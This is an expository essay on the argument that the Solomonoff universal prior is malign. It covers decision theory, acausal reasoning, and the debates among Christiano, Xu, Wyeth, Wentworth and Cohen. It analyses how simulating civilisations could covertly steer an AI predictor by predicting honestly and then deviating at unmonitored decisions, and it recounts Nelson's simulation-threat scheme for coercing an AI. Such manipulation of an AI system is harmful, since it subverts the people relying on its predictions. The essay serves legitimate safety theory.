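# Acausal symmetry as a defence against manipulation through the universal prior

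## Universal priors, self-location and acausal choice

The universal prior is a rule for predicting any kind of data. It gives every possible sequence of observations a probability and favours the sequences that short computer programs can produce. Some short programs compute whole worlds with inhabitants. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that agents in such worlds could steer the predictions of anyone who reasons with this prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) later set out the argument at length. The question here is whether those agents would leave one another alone if they all reasoned with the same prior and each took into account everyone who reasons the same way when choosing what to do.

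### The universal prior

Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and suppose that its programs are strings of 0s and 1s. Now flip a fair coin for each bit of the program and let the machine run. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. Since the coin produces any particular program of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, this comes to

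M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x, followed by anything or nothing. Only minimal programs count, those that would no longer print x if they lost their last bits; otherwise the same program would enter the sum again and again with useless padding at its end. The rule goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964, and many authors call it the Solomonoff prior.

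Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive the formula without assuming a preference for simplicity. They treat all programs of some large length L as equally likely. A program that needs only n of those L bits leaves the other L−n free, so it accounts for 2^(L−n) of the 2^L candidates, a share of 2⁻ⁿ. Each extra bit a program needs therefore halves its weight.

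To predict, a reasoner discards the programs that disagree with the data so far and rescales the weights of the others. After the string x, the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. Two of the programs below are toy examples from *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022). The third program and all the lengths are invented for illustration, and the calculation ignores every other program.

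| Program | Length | Share of weight after ten zeros | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros forever | 10 bits | 16/19 | 0 |
| Zeros, with a one at every eleventh place | 13 bits | 2/19 | 1 |
| Ten zeros, then ones forever | 14 bits | 1/19 | 1 |

The reasoner expects another zero with probability 16/19, about 84 percent. If a one appears instead, the first program drops out and the other two keep their ratio of two to one, so the reasoner now gives probability 2/3 to a zero in the twelfth place. Conditioning never alters the ratio between two programs that both fit the data. A program can therefore match a stream of observations perfectly for a very long time, depart from it at one chosen moment, and still have its full relative weight when that moment arrives. (There is a technical wrinkle: some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). Neth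 describes a rescaling that repairs this.)

The universal prior is attractive because its errors are provably limited. Suppose the data come from a deterministic process, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces them. Let the error at each step be the probability that the reasoner gave to anything other than what happened. Rathmanner and Hutter show that the total error, however long the data run, is at most K ln 2, or about 0.69 for each bit of the shortest program. That program alone contributes 2^(−K) to M at every step, so M of the true data never falls below 2^(−K). M of the true data is also the product of the probabilities that the reasoner gave to the digits that occurred, multiplied by a starting factor of at most one. The negative logarithms of those probabilities therefore sum to at most K ln 2, and one minus a probability is never larger than its negative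 logarithm. For genuinely random data, a similar bound holds for the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities.

If the best program has 1,000 bits, the total error is at most 693, which is negligible across a billion predictions but much less reassuring for someone who cares about ten of them. The worry about manipulation arises because the bound limits the sum of the errors but not when they occur.

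Two further facts qualify the guarantee. First, no algorithm computes the universal prior exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print the right string. Actual reasoners have to approximate it, for instance by stopping the search after a fixed time. Second, program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites the standard theorem that changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, because one machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length. That constant can be arbitrarily large. Neth points out that on a suitably "gruesome" machine, a run of zeros followed by ones counts as simpler than all zeros, so two reasoners with different machines may disagree for a long time before shared data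 bring them into agreement.

### Finding oneself in a world

A world contains the experiences of all its inhabitants, but the reasoner wants to predict one particular stream of data. A program that computes a world must therefore also find where that stream occurs and print what happens there. The part of the program that does this is called the pointer, the "output rule" or the "bridge rule". *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (Christiano, 2011) illustrates this with a description that first states the law the system obeys and then adds: "To find Paul within that system, look over here."

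If the world program takes w bits and the pointer takes q bits, the pair has weight 2^(−(w+q)). Both lengths matter equally, so an observer in a more complicated world can have more weight if a shorter pointer is enough to locate it. For example, with illustrative numbers, an observer who needs a 100-bit pointer in a 200-bit world has a total of 300 bits, while one who needs only a 40-bit pointer in a 230-bit world has a total of 270. The second observer's stream therefore weighs 2³⁰ times as much as the first's, or about a billion times. A stream also gains weight if several pointers lead to it. Eight equally short pointers multiply its weight by eight, as much as saving three bits would.

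Christiano argues that two simulations of the same brain ordinarily give its experiences twice as much probability as one does, but that the physical details of each simulation also matter because they affect how easily a pointer can find it. He imagines a computer two atoms thick that splits into two separate computers. The split doubles the number of copies but makes each one harder to specify, and at least in some circumstances the two effects cancel.

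When used to reason about where one is, this approach is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* builds on ideas of Wei Dai, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Max Tegmark. Under the self-selection assumption, each thinker should regard the present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, and the universal distribution gives the probability of each. UDASSA thus uses a single measure of simplicity both to choose among universes and to count the observers inside each, whereas people more commonly use a separate principle for the counting.

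Finney writes only that he strongly suspects that most of the weight for a person's observations comes from programs with two parts, a description of the universe and a pointer to the person's place in it. A reader commenting on Christiano's post objected that a description of the person's experience by itself might be shorter. Pointers can also be long. In a library that holds every possible book, the directions to a given volume take as much information as its text. Christiano replied that a direct description of a brain and its boundary with the world would be enormously complex, whereas the laws of physics are brief and explain all of it together. His reply is most convincing for an observer with a long and varied record, since a few hundred bits of physics can then save a vast number of bits of raw data. It remains a conjecture about the form of the shortest programs, and the arguments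 about agents in simple worlds depend on it.

If the conjecture holds, a reasoner with the universal prior never has just one possible location. Many pairs of world and pointer can yield the same observations up to now, and the reasoner cannot tell them apart by observation, only weigh them. Dai commented under the same post that UDASSA had been his main approach to such puzzles until he abandoned it for updateless decision theory, which treats uncertainty about one's location as part of the problem of deciding what to do.

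### Choosing against a copy

The standard test case for the relevant decision theories is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent and her twin who must each cooperate or defect. The two know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They decide in separate rooms and cannot communicate. The payoffs, in dollars, are these:

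| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1,000,000 each | agent 0, twin 1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | agent 1,001,000, twin 0 | 1,000 each |

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. The agent's act has no effect on what happens in the other room, so a causal reasoner gives the twin a fixed probability c of cooperating. The expected value of cooperating is then 1,000,000c dollars and that of defecting is 1,000,000c + 1,000 dollars, so defecting is worth 1,000 dollars more whatever the value of c. The twin makes the same calculation, so both defect and each leaves with 1,000 dollars.

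Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if she sets the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs. Here it runs in both rooms, so she considers only the outcomes in which she and her twin choose alike. They each get 1,000,000 if they cooperate and 1,000 if they defect, so both cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares coin the term "subjunctive dependence" for the way the twin's choice depends on the agent's. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both answer 7336 when someone asks for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other. They agree because they compute the same function, and if that function had a different value, both would display a different answer. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the second would still be pink if the first were green.

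The copy need not be perfect, either. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches one's own move 90 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, a 90 percent match makes cooperation worth 900,000 and defection worth 101,000. Cooperation is worth more than defection whenever the match rate exceeds 50.05 percent. The threshold is this low because mutual cooperation yields a thousand times as much as mutual defection in this game, and a larger reward for defecting against a cooperator would raise it.

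Decision theorists disagree about whether any of this is rational. Soares and Fallenstein themselves report that many consider it rational to defect even against a perfect copy, since defection does better whichever move the copy makes. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, attributes the disagreement to how Yudkowsky and Soares measure success. They judge a pattern of behaviour by how well the agents who follow it do, and a causal decision theorist need not accept that test. Functional decision theory also has a technical difficulty, because an agent using it must ask what would follow if a fixed function gave an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of their theory. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*,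 add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover these logical dependencies by observation and experiment.

An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that looks best under its prior, before it conditions on its observations. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Being updateless changes nothing in the plain copy game, because neither twin observes anything before choosing. MacDermott and colleagues note that an updateless reasoner with an ordinary causal picture of the world would still defect.

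A small change to the game, made up here for illustration, shows the difference. A fair coin names one twin the giver and the other the receiver, and both learn their roles. The giver may then pay 1,000 to have the receiver get 1,000,000. Each twin wants money only for herself. An agent who reasons from the knowledge that she is the giver refuses, because paying is a pure loss to her. Before the toss, however, if both twins follow the policy "pay if named the giver", each has an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining 1,000,000, an average gain of 499,500. An agent who is updateless and also regards her policy as shared with her twin will therefore pay. She keeps her money if either condition is missing. Even if she is updateless, when she takes her twin's policy as fixed, her own willingness to pay costs her 500 on average and brings her nothing.

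The published theories generally contain both elements. MacDermott and colleagues classify functional decision theory as updateless, and Dai's proposal likewise treats the agent as choosing for every place where the same computation occurs. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, imagines an algorithm that cares about how a whole list of programs turns out, where each program is a world that may call on the algorithm at some point. Given an input, the algorithm works out what would happen across the entire list for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets the probability of any world to zero and rescales. Worlds in which the input does not occur and on which the output has no bearing simply make no difference to the comparison. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out a later version in which the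 agent first scores every policy f by

EU(f) = Σ P(E given f) × U(E),

where E ranges over the ways in which all the programs might run and U(E) is the value of each. The agent finds the policy with the highest score before any input arrives, and afterwards looks up what that policy prescribes. If the list contains all programs, with weights of 2 to the minus their length, this is a decision rule built directly on the universal prior.

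### Agreement without a signal

"Acausal" describes influence or agreement between parties who have no causal contact and rely on reasoning about each other. The twins in their separate rooms exchange nothing. Each works out what a reasoner in her position will conclude, knowing that the other is in the same position. LessWrong's article on acausal trade connects the idea with Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", which he illustrated with a game for twenty players who cannot communicate. A player who asks for a billion dollars gets it only if nobody else asks. If everyone reasons alike, the best common plan is for each player to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Exactly one player then asks about 38 percent of the time, whereas nobody would ever win if all twenty followed a plan that gave them the same definite answer.

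A player gains nothing by planning to cooperate with an exact copy and then breaking the plan at the last moment, when the other can no longer respond, because the copy follows the same decision procedure and breaks the plan too. Agents that are not copies need some other link between their decisions. In acausal trade, as LessWrong's article defines it, the two agents may differ in their goals and in how they are built, provided each can predict the other well enough to foresee a plan to cheat.

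Agents in different worlds of the universal prior are more isolated from each other than two prisoners are, because each program in the sum runs on its own and no event inside one can alter what another prints. Such agents can only infer things about each other, including which short programs produce agents, how much weight those agents carry, and how they would decide. The rules of the copy game specify how the other player will decide, but agents in different worlds have to estimate this, and a causal reasoner would have no use for the estimate even if it were exact.

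## The argument that the universal prior can be manipulated

A reasoner who uses the universal prior takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all programs, so agents who control the output of a heavily weighted program can change the reasoner's predictions without any causal contact. A manipulator is an agent or civilisation that tries to change predictions made in another world in this way. Its target is a reasoner in that world who bases important decisions on the universal prior. The prior is malign if, once it is conditioned on the target's data, manipulators control enough of its weight to steer important predictions.

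### Influencing a reasoner by simulating it

The basic idea is older than the argument about the universal prior. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed simulation as a last line of defence against a hostile AI, first on the SL4 mailing list and then on a blog. People who had no power over such an AI would try to convince it that it might be in a simulation, and that whoever ran the simulation would reward it for treating them well. Nelson granted that no human would fall for this, but thought an AI might. The title of one of the blog posts, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), refers to a philosopher who had described a similar case with humans in 2004.

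Nelson worked through an example with AIXI-tl, Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that uses programs to predict and acts to maximise its reward. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI, and a coin toss decides who gets to try. Alice would succeed, but Bob would build AIXI-tl by mistake. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her AI will build AIXI-tl inside a simulation and feed it exactly what it would have observed had Bob won. Her AI will shut AIXI-tl down unless AIXI-tl leaves people reasonably free.

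AIXI-tl then receives the same data whoever won. Two programs fit those data, and they differ mainly in how they locate the agent's inputs and outputs. One might pick out the first powerful AI and the other the second. The difference between their lengths determines the ratio of their probabilities. Nelson assigns a value of 1 to seizing the world outright and 0.999 to seizing it but sparing people, so AIXI-tl will spare people if it gives the simulation a probability above about one in a thousand. The probability is that high as long as the program for the simulated case is no more than about ten bits longer than the other.

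Here the simulator and the target share a history up to the coin toss, and the target hears of the plan beforehand. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes a problem closer to the later argument. One difficulty with defining a person mathematically by the simplest program that behaves as they do is that an agent with far greater resources may be simulating them.

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Nelson with an earlier, less general version. Christiano declined the credit in the comments, saying that the issue had been clear to many people before he wrote about it. In the version that Arbital describes, the AI reasons abstractly about what distant superintelligences would do, and is manipulated through its own model of them. A superintelligence would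 therefore prefer the AI to expect simulations without anyone having to run them. Manipulators of the universal prior cannot avoid the computation in this way, because the prior sums over what programs actually output.

### Christiano's premises

Christiano's 2016 argument needs neither a shared history nor an announcement. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates it, it has roughly these premises:

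1. Some very short programs compute whole worlds, and agents with preferences arise in some of those worlds.
2. Some of these agents discover that their world has simple laws, and infer that what they do affects the universal prior.
3. They look for other worlds in which someone bases an important decision on that prior.
4. They work out what data the decision-maker has observed and write the same data to a place in their own world that a short pointer would read.
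5. When they come to the decision, they stop continuing the data accurately and write whatever serves their own ends.

If all this happens, some pair of world and pointer matches the target's record perfectly until the decision and then departs from it. The honest program is the one that computes the target's own world and points to the target in it. Conditioning on the record does not reduce the pair's weight relative to the honest program's. The conclusion that the prior is malign also requires that the total weight of the manipulators' programs is not much less than that of the honest program.

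For the first premise, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Enthusiasts for very short code have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an instruction to read a certain cell at certain intervals. With the 6-byte version, the total is 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess. Patterns of about a dozen cells are known to grow forever or, in a variant of the game, to copy themselves, but that is far from intelligent life. However, the world only has to be simple compared with the other programs that predict the target equally well. Life may take ages to evolve there, but this does not count against it, because the universal prior ignores running time.

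The agents cannot see the pointer because it is outside their world, so they have to work out which pointers would be short and then take control of the places those pointers would read. Xu gives an example from our own universe. Consider a program that computes the universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control what it prints by moving iron. They would gain almost nothing, because such a complicated pointer has very little weight, but in the Game of Life a cell that was alive at the start might have a much shorter description. Whether agents could find and control a channel with a short description is disputed.

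*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's description of the search. The agents look especially for decision-makers whose version of the prior gives a lot of weight to the agents' world. They pick one at random, favouring those that matter most to them and over whom they have most leverage, and write out the data they expect that decision-maker to see. Ignoring all other data streams gives them more weight on the few they imitate, which is their selection advantage. Xu's example of a decision worth influencing is which program to write and run next. By controlling the answer, the agents could get people to run a program that serves the agents' values, or even one that contains the agents.

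The argument does not require most civilisations to be able or willing to do any of this. Xu describes it as closer to a claim that something exists than a claim about all cases, because a single sufficiently simple world with willing inhabitants would be enough.

Xu uses an analogy to explain why the shortest way to predict a person might run through another universe. In an invented version of Python, programmers must type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest version of nearly any program in the new language is the ordinary Python version in quotation marks, passed to that command. If someone had designed the new language to be safer than Python, its shortest programs would bypass the safety features.

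A program could similarly predict what somebody will type next indirectly, by simulating the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe. Simulating the universe may well take a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the universe had simpler starting conditions, although the program then needs a longer pointer to find the person. The program could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

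### Comparing a world with its simulation

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth considers how much longer that last program is. Wyeth had earlier published a rebuttal of Christiano's argument, and here quotes a calculation that Wei Dai made in reply to the rebuttal. Wyeth calls the target's world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria.

Dai assumes that both worlds are deterministic and obey the same laws of physics but start from different conditions. Adversaria's civilisation has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each is something like a full-scale physical reconstruction, with hidden machines that can intervene in crucial events. Let K stand for the length of the shortest description of a thing, given whatever the program has already specified. The program for the real Predictoria then has length

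K(laws) + K(Predictoria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the planet),

and the program for one of the simulations has length

K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting conditions) + K(pointer to the simulation).

The laws add equally to the length of both programs, so they cancel out. Adversaria's starting conditions don't need to be more complicated than Predictoria's, because Adversaria's program doesn't describe the simulators, their technology or their plans. These all arise as the laws run forward from the starting conditions. Dai concludes that each simulation gets about as much weight as the real planet, so the trillion simulations together far outweigh it.

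The conclusion holds even if a simulation takes somewhat more bits to specify than the real planet. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 500 bits, Predictoria's starting conditions 100 and the pointer to the planet 300, for a total of 900. If Adversaria has the same laws but its starting conditions take 110 bits and the pointer to a simulation 310, the total is 920, and one simulation has about a millionth of the real planet's weight. A trillion simulations together still outweigh the planet by nearly a million to one. In general, a trillion copies can make up for just under 40 extra bits each.

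A pointer to one of a trillion equally accessible simulations needs about 40 bits to distinguish it from the others, which cancels the gain from their number. Their number is therefore an advantage only if pointing to the actual planet takes about as many bits as pointing to one simulation, since the planet must also be distinguished from many similar places. This is fairly plausible if the simulations are full-scale reconstructions, because one planet in a crowded universe should be about as hard to find as another. It is less obvious if they exist only as patterns inside a computer.

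Dai adds the condition that worlds like Adversaria must not be much rarer, by weight, than worlds like Predictoria, so a civilisation that reaches Predictoria's stage must be fairly likely to build and use such simulations. If only one in a thousand did, the penalty would be about ten bits, and Dai expects the large number of simulations to outweigh penalties of that kind.

Wyeth reduces the general case to whether Adversaria's laws of physics take more bits to specify than a pointer to the target within Predictoria. Adversaria simulates only worlds with decision-makers in them, so its program can leave out most of that pointer. The honest program has to specify that the observations come from a robot or a brain and not from the inside of a star. Wyeth cannot tell which program is shorter, but notes that Adversaria would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have inhabitants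 with enormous computing power who care a great deal about other worlds. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, but sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

Before changing position, Wyeth had objected that none of this counts as an attack. If the universal prior is the right way to weigh evidence and gives high probability to a simulation, then perhaps the reasoner ought to believe in the simulation. A peculiarity of the prior undermined this objection. The prior treats the reasoner as a spectator of a stream of data and gives no extra weight to programs in which the stream feeds a predictor. People know that anything making inferences about their universe is part of it. A reasoner with the universal prior does not assume this, so it is surprised to find its data coming from a robot's sensors, and the hypothesis of simulators who care about decision-makers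 removes the surprise. Wyeth compares this to a person arguing that a conscious creator must have wanted them to exist, since they could so easily have been a rock.

A reviewer commenting under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* also sees the weakness here, and thinks it extends well beyond the universal prior. In the reviewer's view, any powerful reasoner is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses as direct accounts of its own observations, and is clever enough to estimate what simulators would want.

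### Does deviating cost extra bits?

A natural objection is that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then turns malign must be longer than one which keeps predicting correctly, because it needs everything in the correct program plus an instruction to switch. If so, a correct program would always have more weight in the prior than a malign one.

This is true when the switch is written into the program. Among the toy programs in the previous section, "ten zeros, then ones forever" was longer than "zeros forever" because it had to specify where the change came. Xu answers that the manipulators' program contains no such specification. It consists of laws, starting conditions and a pointer, none of which refers to the target, the target's data or the moment of decision. Agents within the computed world work those out. They have a reason to predict well at first and deviate later,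 and the program does not have to describe their reasons or their bodies.

The objection also assumes that a program which reproduces the target's data must contain a description of the target's world at least as long as the honest program. But a short program can produce things that are hard to describe individually. A one-line program can print all the whole numbers in order, and it will eventually print million-digit numbers that no short program could print alone. In the same way, a short program for Adversaria can lead to a detailed simulation of Predictoria. Removing the deviation could even make the program longer, because keeping Adversaria's accurate predictions without its interference would require an extra instruction to block the interference.

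So the objection doesn't prove in general that honest programs are shorter, and the reply doesn't show that manipulative ones are. The honest competitor to Adversaria is Predictoria itself with a pointer to the target, and nobody knows which of the two is shorter.

### The error bound and decisions without feedback

John Wentworth raised a different objection in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, based on the guarantee that the prior's total error is limited. Agents inside the prior cannot keep their influence, because they lose weight whenever they use it. Wentworth argued that the manipulators must therefore disappear if the reasoner gets enough data before it is asked for anything, though no one can calculate how much is enough.

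With the 1,000-bit program of the earlier example, the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to what really happened can sum to at most 693. Suppose that manipulators hold 90 percent of the weight at some decision and all predict the same falsehood. The truth then had a probability of only 10 percent, which uses up about 2.3 of the 693. They can do this at most 300 times in all, whether the reasoner makes a thousand predictions or a billion. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

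Dai had suggested a way around such losses. Once a simulation has departed from Predictoria's real history, Adversaria can shut it down and use the computing power for a new one that starts from the undisturbed history, so the combined weight of the simulations never declines. Wyeth replies that a full description of a simulation must also specify the moment of intervention, and few moments have short descriptions. At most 1,023 can have one of under ten bits, however long history lasts. Moments with short descriptions therefore become rarer and rarer, and Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody is going to intervene. Wyeth must be right about this in the long run, because the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far but will depart from them later can only shrink towards zero, while the honest program keeps its full weight. But the process may be very slow, and Wyeth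 allows that fear of Adversaria could influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important moments.

Wentworth also pointed out that the guarantee covers only computable worlds. Because the universal prior is not computable, the guarantee does not cover a world that contains a second reasoner of the same kind, or a world that reacts to the reasoner's own predictions. Someone with a copy of the reasoner could look up each prediction in advance and make the opposite happen, and then even a random program would predict better. Wentworth inferred that manipulation is a problem with using the prior in particular environments, and expected it to disappear once researchers had a good general account of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

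Christiano replied that manipulation is possible if the reasoner gets no feedback on some important decisions and the manipulators can recognise which ones. They can then predict honestly everywhere else. The error bound doesn't prevent this, because it limits errors only on data that eventually arrive. For example, a government might ask what a panel of experts would conclude after a century of study, then act on the prediction at once without convening the panel. The true answer never enters the data, so the manipulators lose no weight for a false prediction. Feedback that comes too late is not much better. If the first manipulated decision is a catastrophe, the manipulators lose their weight only after they have got what they wanted. Christiano conceded that the problem is unimportant for anyone who gets feedback on every important decision and has time to recover from the bad ones.

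Wentworth agreed that feedback was closer to the central issue, but thought that catastrophes were irrelevant. He argued that we need to be able to tell which answer is right in every class of problem a manipulator could recognise, so that training on such cases beforehand can eliminate the manipulators. Christiano replied that we also have to find the relevant cases, and that a system that has never met one may fail disastrously the first time it does. Christiano's position seems stronger when the decision is unique, because a manipulator can wait for the one case that nobody thought to include in training.

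A comment under the Arbital article distinguishes a severe version of the problem from a milder one. An AI that was 99.999 percent sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes before it changed its mind, which the commenter considers a failure to learn. An AI with the milder version would make only a few mistakes, which people could correct. But even a few would be dangerous, because they could occur in every prediction system at once and last until someone intervened.

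Christiano did not think that the malignness of the universal prior was likely to matter much in realistic cases. He wrote that the problem comes from being far weaker than the agents inside one's own prior, and that there are other reasons to avoid that position.

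## The advantages a manipulator needs over its target

Christiano traced the problem to a reasoner being far weaker than the agents inside its own prior, but a reasoner can be weaker in several ways. The manipulators' world may have a shorter description than the target's, or more computing power. The manipulators may control an output channel that a short pointer would read. They may also have a lot to gain in the target's world and little to fear from manipulation themselves. Manipulators may have some of these advantages without the others, and the argument relies on some much more than on others.

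In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth says that Adversaria, the manipulators' world, needs more than simplicity, computing power and a strong interest in other worlds. Intelligent life has to evolve there, because it would be simpler to specify the target directly than to write intelligence into the program by hand. It has to evolve fairly soon, because a late moment can take many bits to specify. The inhabitants may also have to coordinate with everyone else who is trying the same thing. Predictoria, the target's world, must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria will need far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's reasoner must also be able to reason about Adversaria. Wyeth adds that even if all these conditions hold, Adversaria starts with no drastic advantage over the alternatives.

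### How short the description has to be

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates that it takes 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits, to specify a world with agents and a usable output channel. Manipulators also have a selection advantage, which is the weight they gain by imitating only important streams. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a universal machine that gives the manipulators' own world a short description. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, which adds another factor of a thousand. Each factor of a thousand is worth about 10 bits, so the manipulators gain 30 to 40 bits, which is less than the 80 or more needed to specify their world and output channel.

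Rather than compare these two figures, Xu compares the 1,000 bytes with the information in the target's observations, which Xu puts at a megabyte or more, and concludes that the manipulators have plenty of room. A commenter objected that the manipulators are competing with the honest program, which should be much shorter than the raw data. Xu replied that the megabyte already referred to the length of the shortest program for the data. The comparison still fails, because the manipulators also have to single out this target from all the others.

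A rough calculation, made here for illustration, shows why. Suppose the honest program is h bits long. The manipulators discard every stream that doesn't interest them and divide their effort among the rest in proportion to prior weight. If the streams they keep make up a fraction 2^(−g) of the total weight, this target gets a share 2^(−(h−g)) of their effort. Specifying their own world and channel takes another a bits. Their weight on the target's data is then 2^(−(a+h−g)), against 2^(−h) for the honest program. The h cancels, so the honest program's length doesn't affect the comparison, and the manipulators outweigh it only if g is larger than a. With the most favourable of Xu's figures, g is 40 and a is 80, so the manipulators have about a trillionth of the honest program's weight.

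A manipulator's world has to be simple compared with the selection advantage, but it doesn't strictly have to be simpler than the target's world. If Xu's numbers are right, the first test is much harder to meet than the second.

These figures may well be too unfavourable to the manipulators. Xu's 128-bit (16-byte) example includes 64 bits for one particular starting pattern in the Game of Life. If one such pattern in a thousand led to intelligent life, all the successful patterns together would have as much weight as a single program that used only 10 bits for the pattern, and the total would fall to 74 bits. A friend of Xu's thinks the six-byte version of the game contains only about four bytes of information, which would reduce the total to 58. In 2016, Christiano thought it plausible that manipulators hold more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior, conditional on someone using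 it for anything interesting. That is a penalty of only 20 to 30 bits, which Xu's selection advantage would roughly offset.

The advantage may also be larger than 40 bits. Xu counts the choice of machine and the importance of the decision, but most of the streams a pointer could pick out don't belong to a reasoner. Christiano also suggested that manipulators might judge which worlds are likely better than any one programming language does. No one has measured any of these quantities. A reviewer of Xu's post asked for at least a rough count, among programs of the relevant lengths, of the worlds with manipulators and of the people who use the prior to make decisions. The reviewer noted that none of the counterarguments Xu considers addresses this.

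Xu suggests that a target could remove part of the manipulators' advantage by choosing its universal machine based on very precise historical data. Manipulators would then have to compute that history before they knew which machine to aim at. This could remove the 20 to 30 bits they gain from knowing the machine, unless some of them can compute the history with little computing power.

### A channel its users cannot see

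The manipulators' data must also appear where some short program will read them. Manipulators may be unable to use the simplest pointers. One might read a cell of the Game of Life from the first step, long before anyone exists to control it. Others might read too fast for any physical device to keep up, although manipulators could compute their whole message beforehand and broadcast it later. Christiano answers that the honest pointer has the same difficulty, since it too must start at a particular late moment. Very large numbers can have short descriptions, so manipulators who survive long enough can wait for a moment that is easy to specify. A program could also start reading when a rare pattern appears, which would give the manipulators as much time as they liked. This weakens Wyeth's worry about late arrivals.

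In 2021 the researcher Michael Cohen made a more basic objection, which led to a long exchange with Christiano. Cohen pictured a machine with work tapes, on which the agents' world runs, and an output tape that the machine can write to but never read, so nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes. The agents can therefore learn everything about their physics and still have no evidence about which events in their world produce output. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given state, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0. Cohen argued that a region of their world that looks special to the agents is no more likely to control the output than any other, and that they therefore cannot manipulate anything on purpose.

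Christiano replied with a story about a civilisation that discovers that a 22-state Turing machine describes its entire physics. It has studied vast numbers of other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million defines its universal prior in terms of such machines. It considers all the ways someone might add an output rule to its physics, sets aside those it can't influence, and writes its message in as many of the remaining places as its resources allow. It might encode the message in the most energetic events in the universe, in star-sized clumps of matter, or in a quadrillion cameras.

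The civilisation never finds out whether its manipulation works. Christiano thinks it doesn't need to, because whoever built the camera that feeds the target's predictor didn't know the output rule either. Most possible output rules don't read that camera. He supposed, using arbitrary figures, that a fraction 2^(−1000) of them read a given camera on Earth and 2^(−600) read the highest-energy events. A message in those events would then have 2^400 times the weight of the camera.

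The symmetry between 0 and 1 hinders the agents less than it first seems to. Suppose they want the target to see 0110 and then expect a 1. If the output rule swaps the digits, it prints 10010, not the correct record followed by the wrong prediction. The first digit already contradicts the target's data, so the rule is eliminated. The agents lose half of the possible rules, or one bit, and Christiano pointed out that the honest program loses the same bit.

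Cohen answered by counting the possible output rules. A machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape has 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That makes 3^80 possible rules, and guessing the right one takes about 127 bits. He granted that the agents know the output is probably simple relative to their physics, so writing a string anywhere in their world makes it slightly more likely to be the output. He thought this gave them extremely limited control. Christiano replied that they needn't guess the exact rule, because a message can reach the output under many rules at once.

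Cohen also proposed a competitor to both the camera and the manipulators, a program with no agents in it that would search through possible worlds for important predictions and copy the data that go into them. It would have the same selection advantage as the manipulators but no motive to deceive. He estimated the costs as follows, with a wide range around each figure.

| What the program has to specify or bring about | Cohen's estimate, in bits |
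|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 |
| The agents guess well about a channel they can control | 40, later 25 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 |
| They decide to deceive the target | 5 |
| Total for manipulators | 96, later 81 |
| Direct search without agents | 30 |

On these figures, the harmless search program outweighs the manipulators by at least 51 bits. Christiano thought anything such a program could search for would have a simpler counterpart that agents could manufacture, such as a beacon built to be found. Cohen accepted that a program that looked for deliberate beacons would save many bits on the first three rows. The two decisions together account for 20 bits, which implies that only about one civilisation in a million attempts manipulation. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low but not indefensible.

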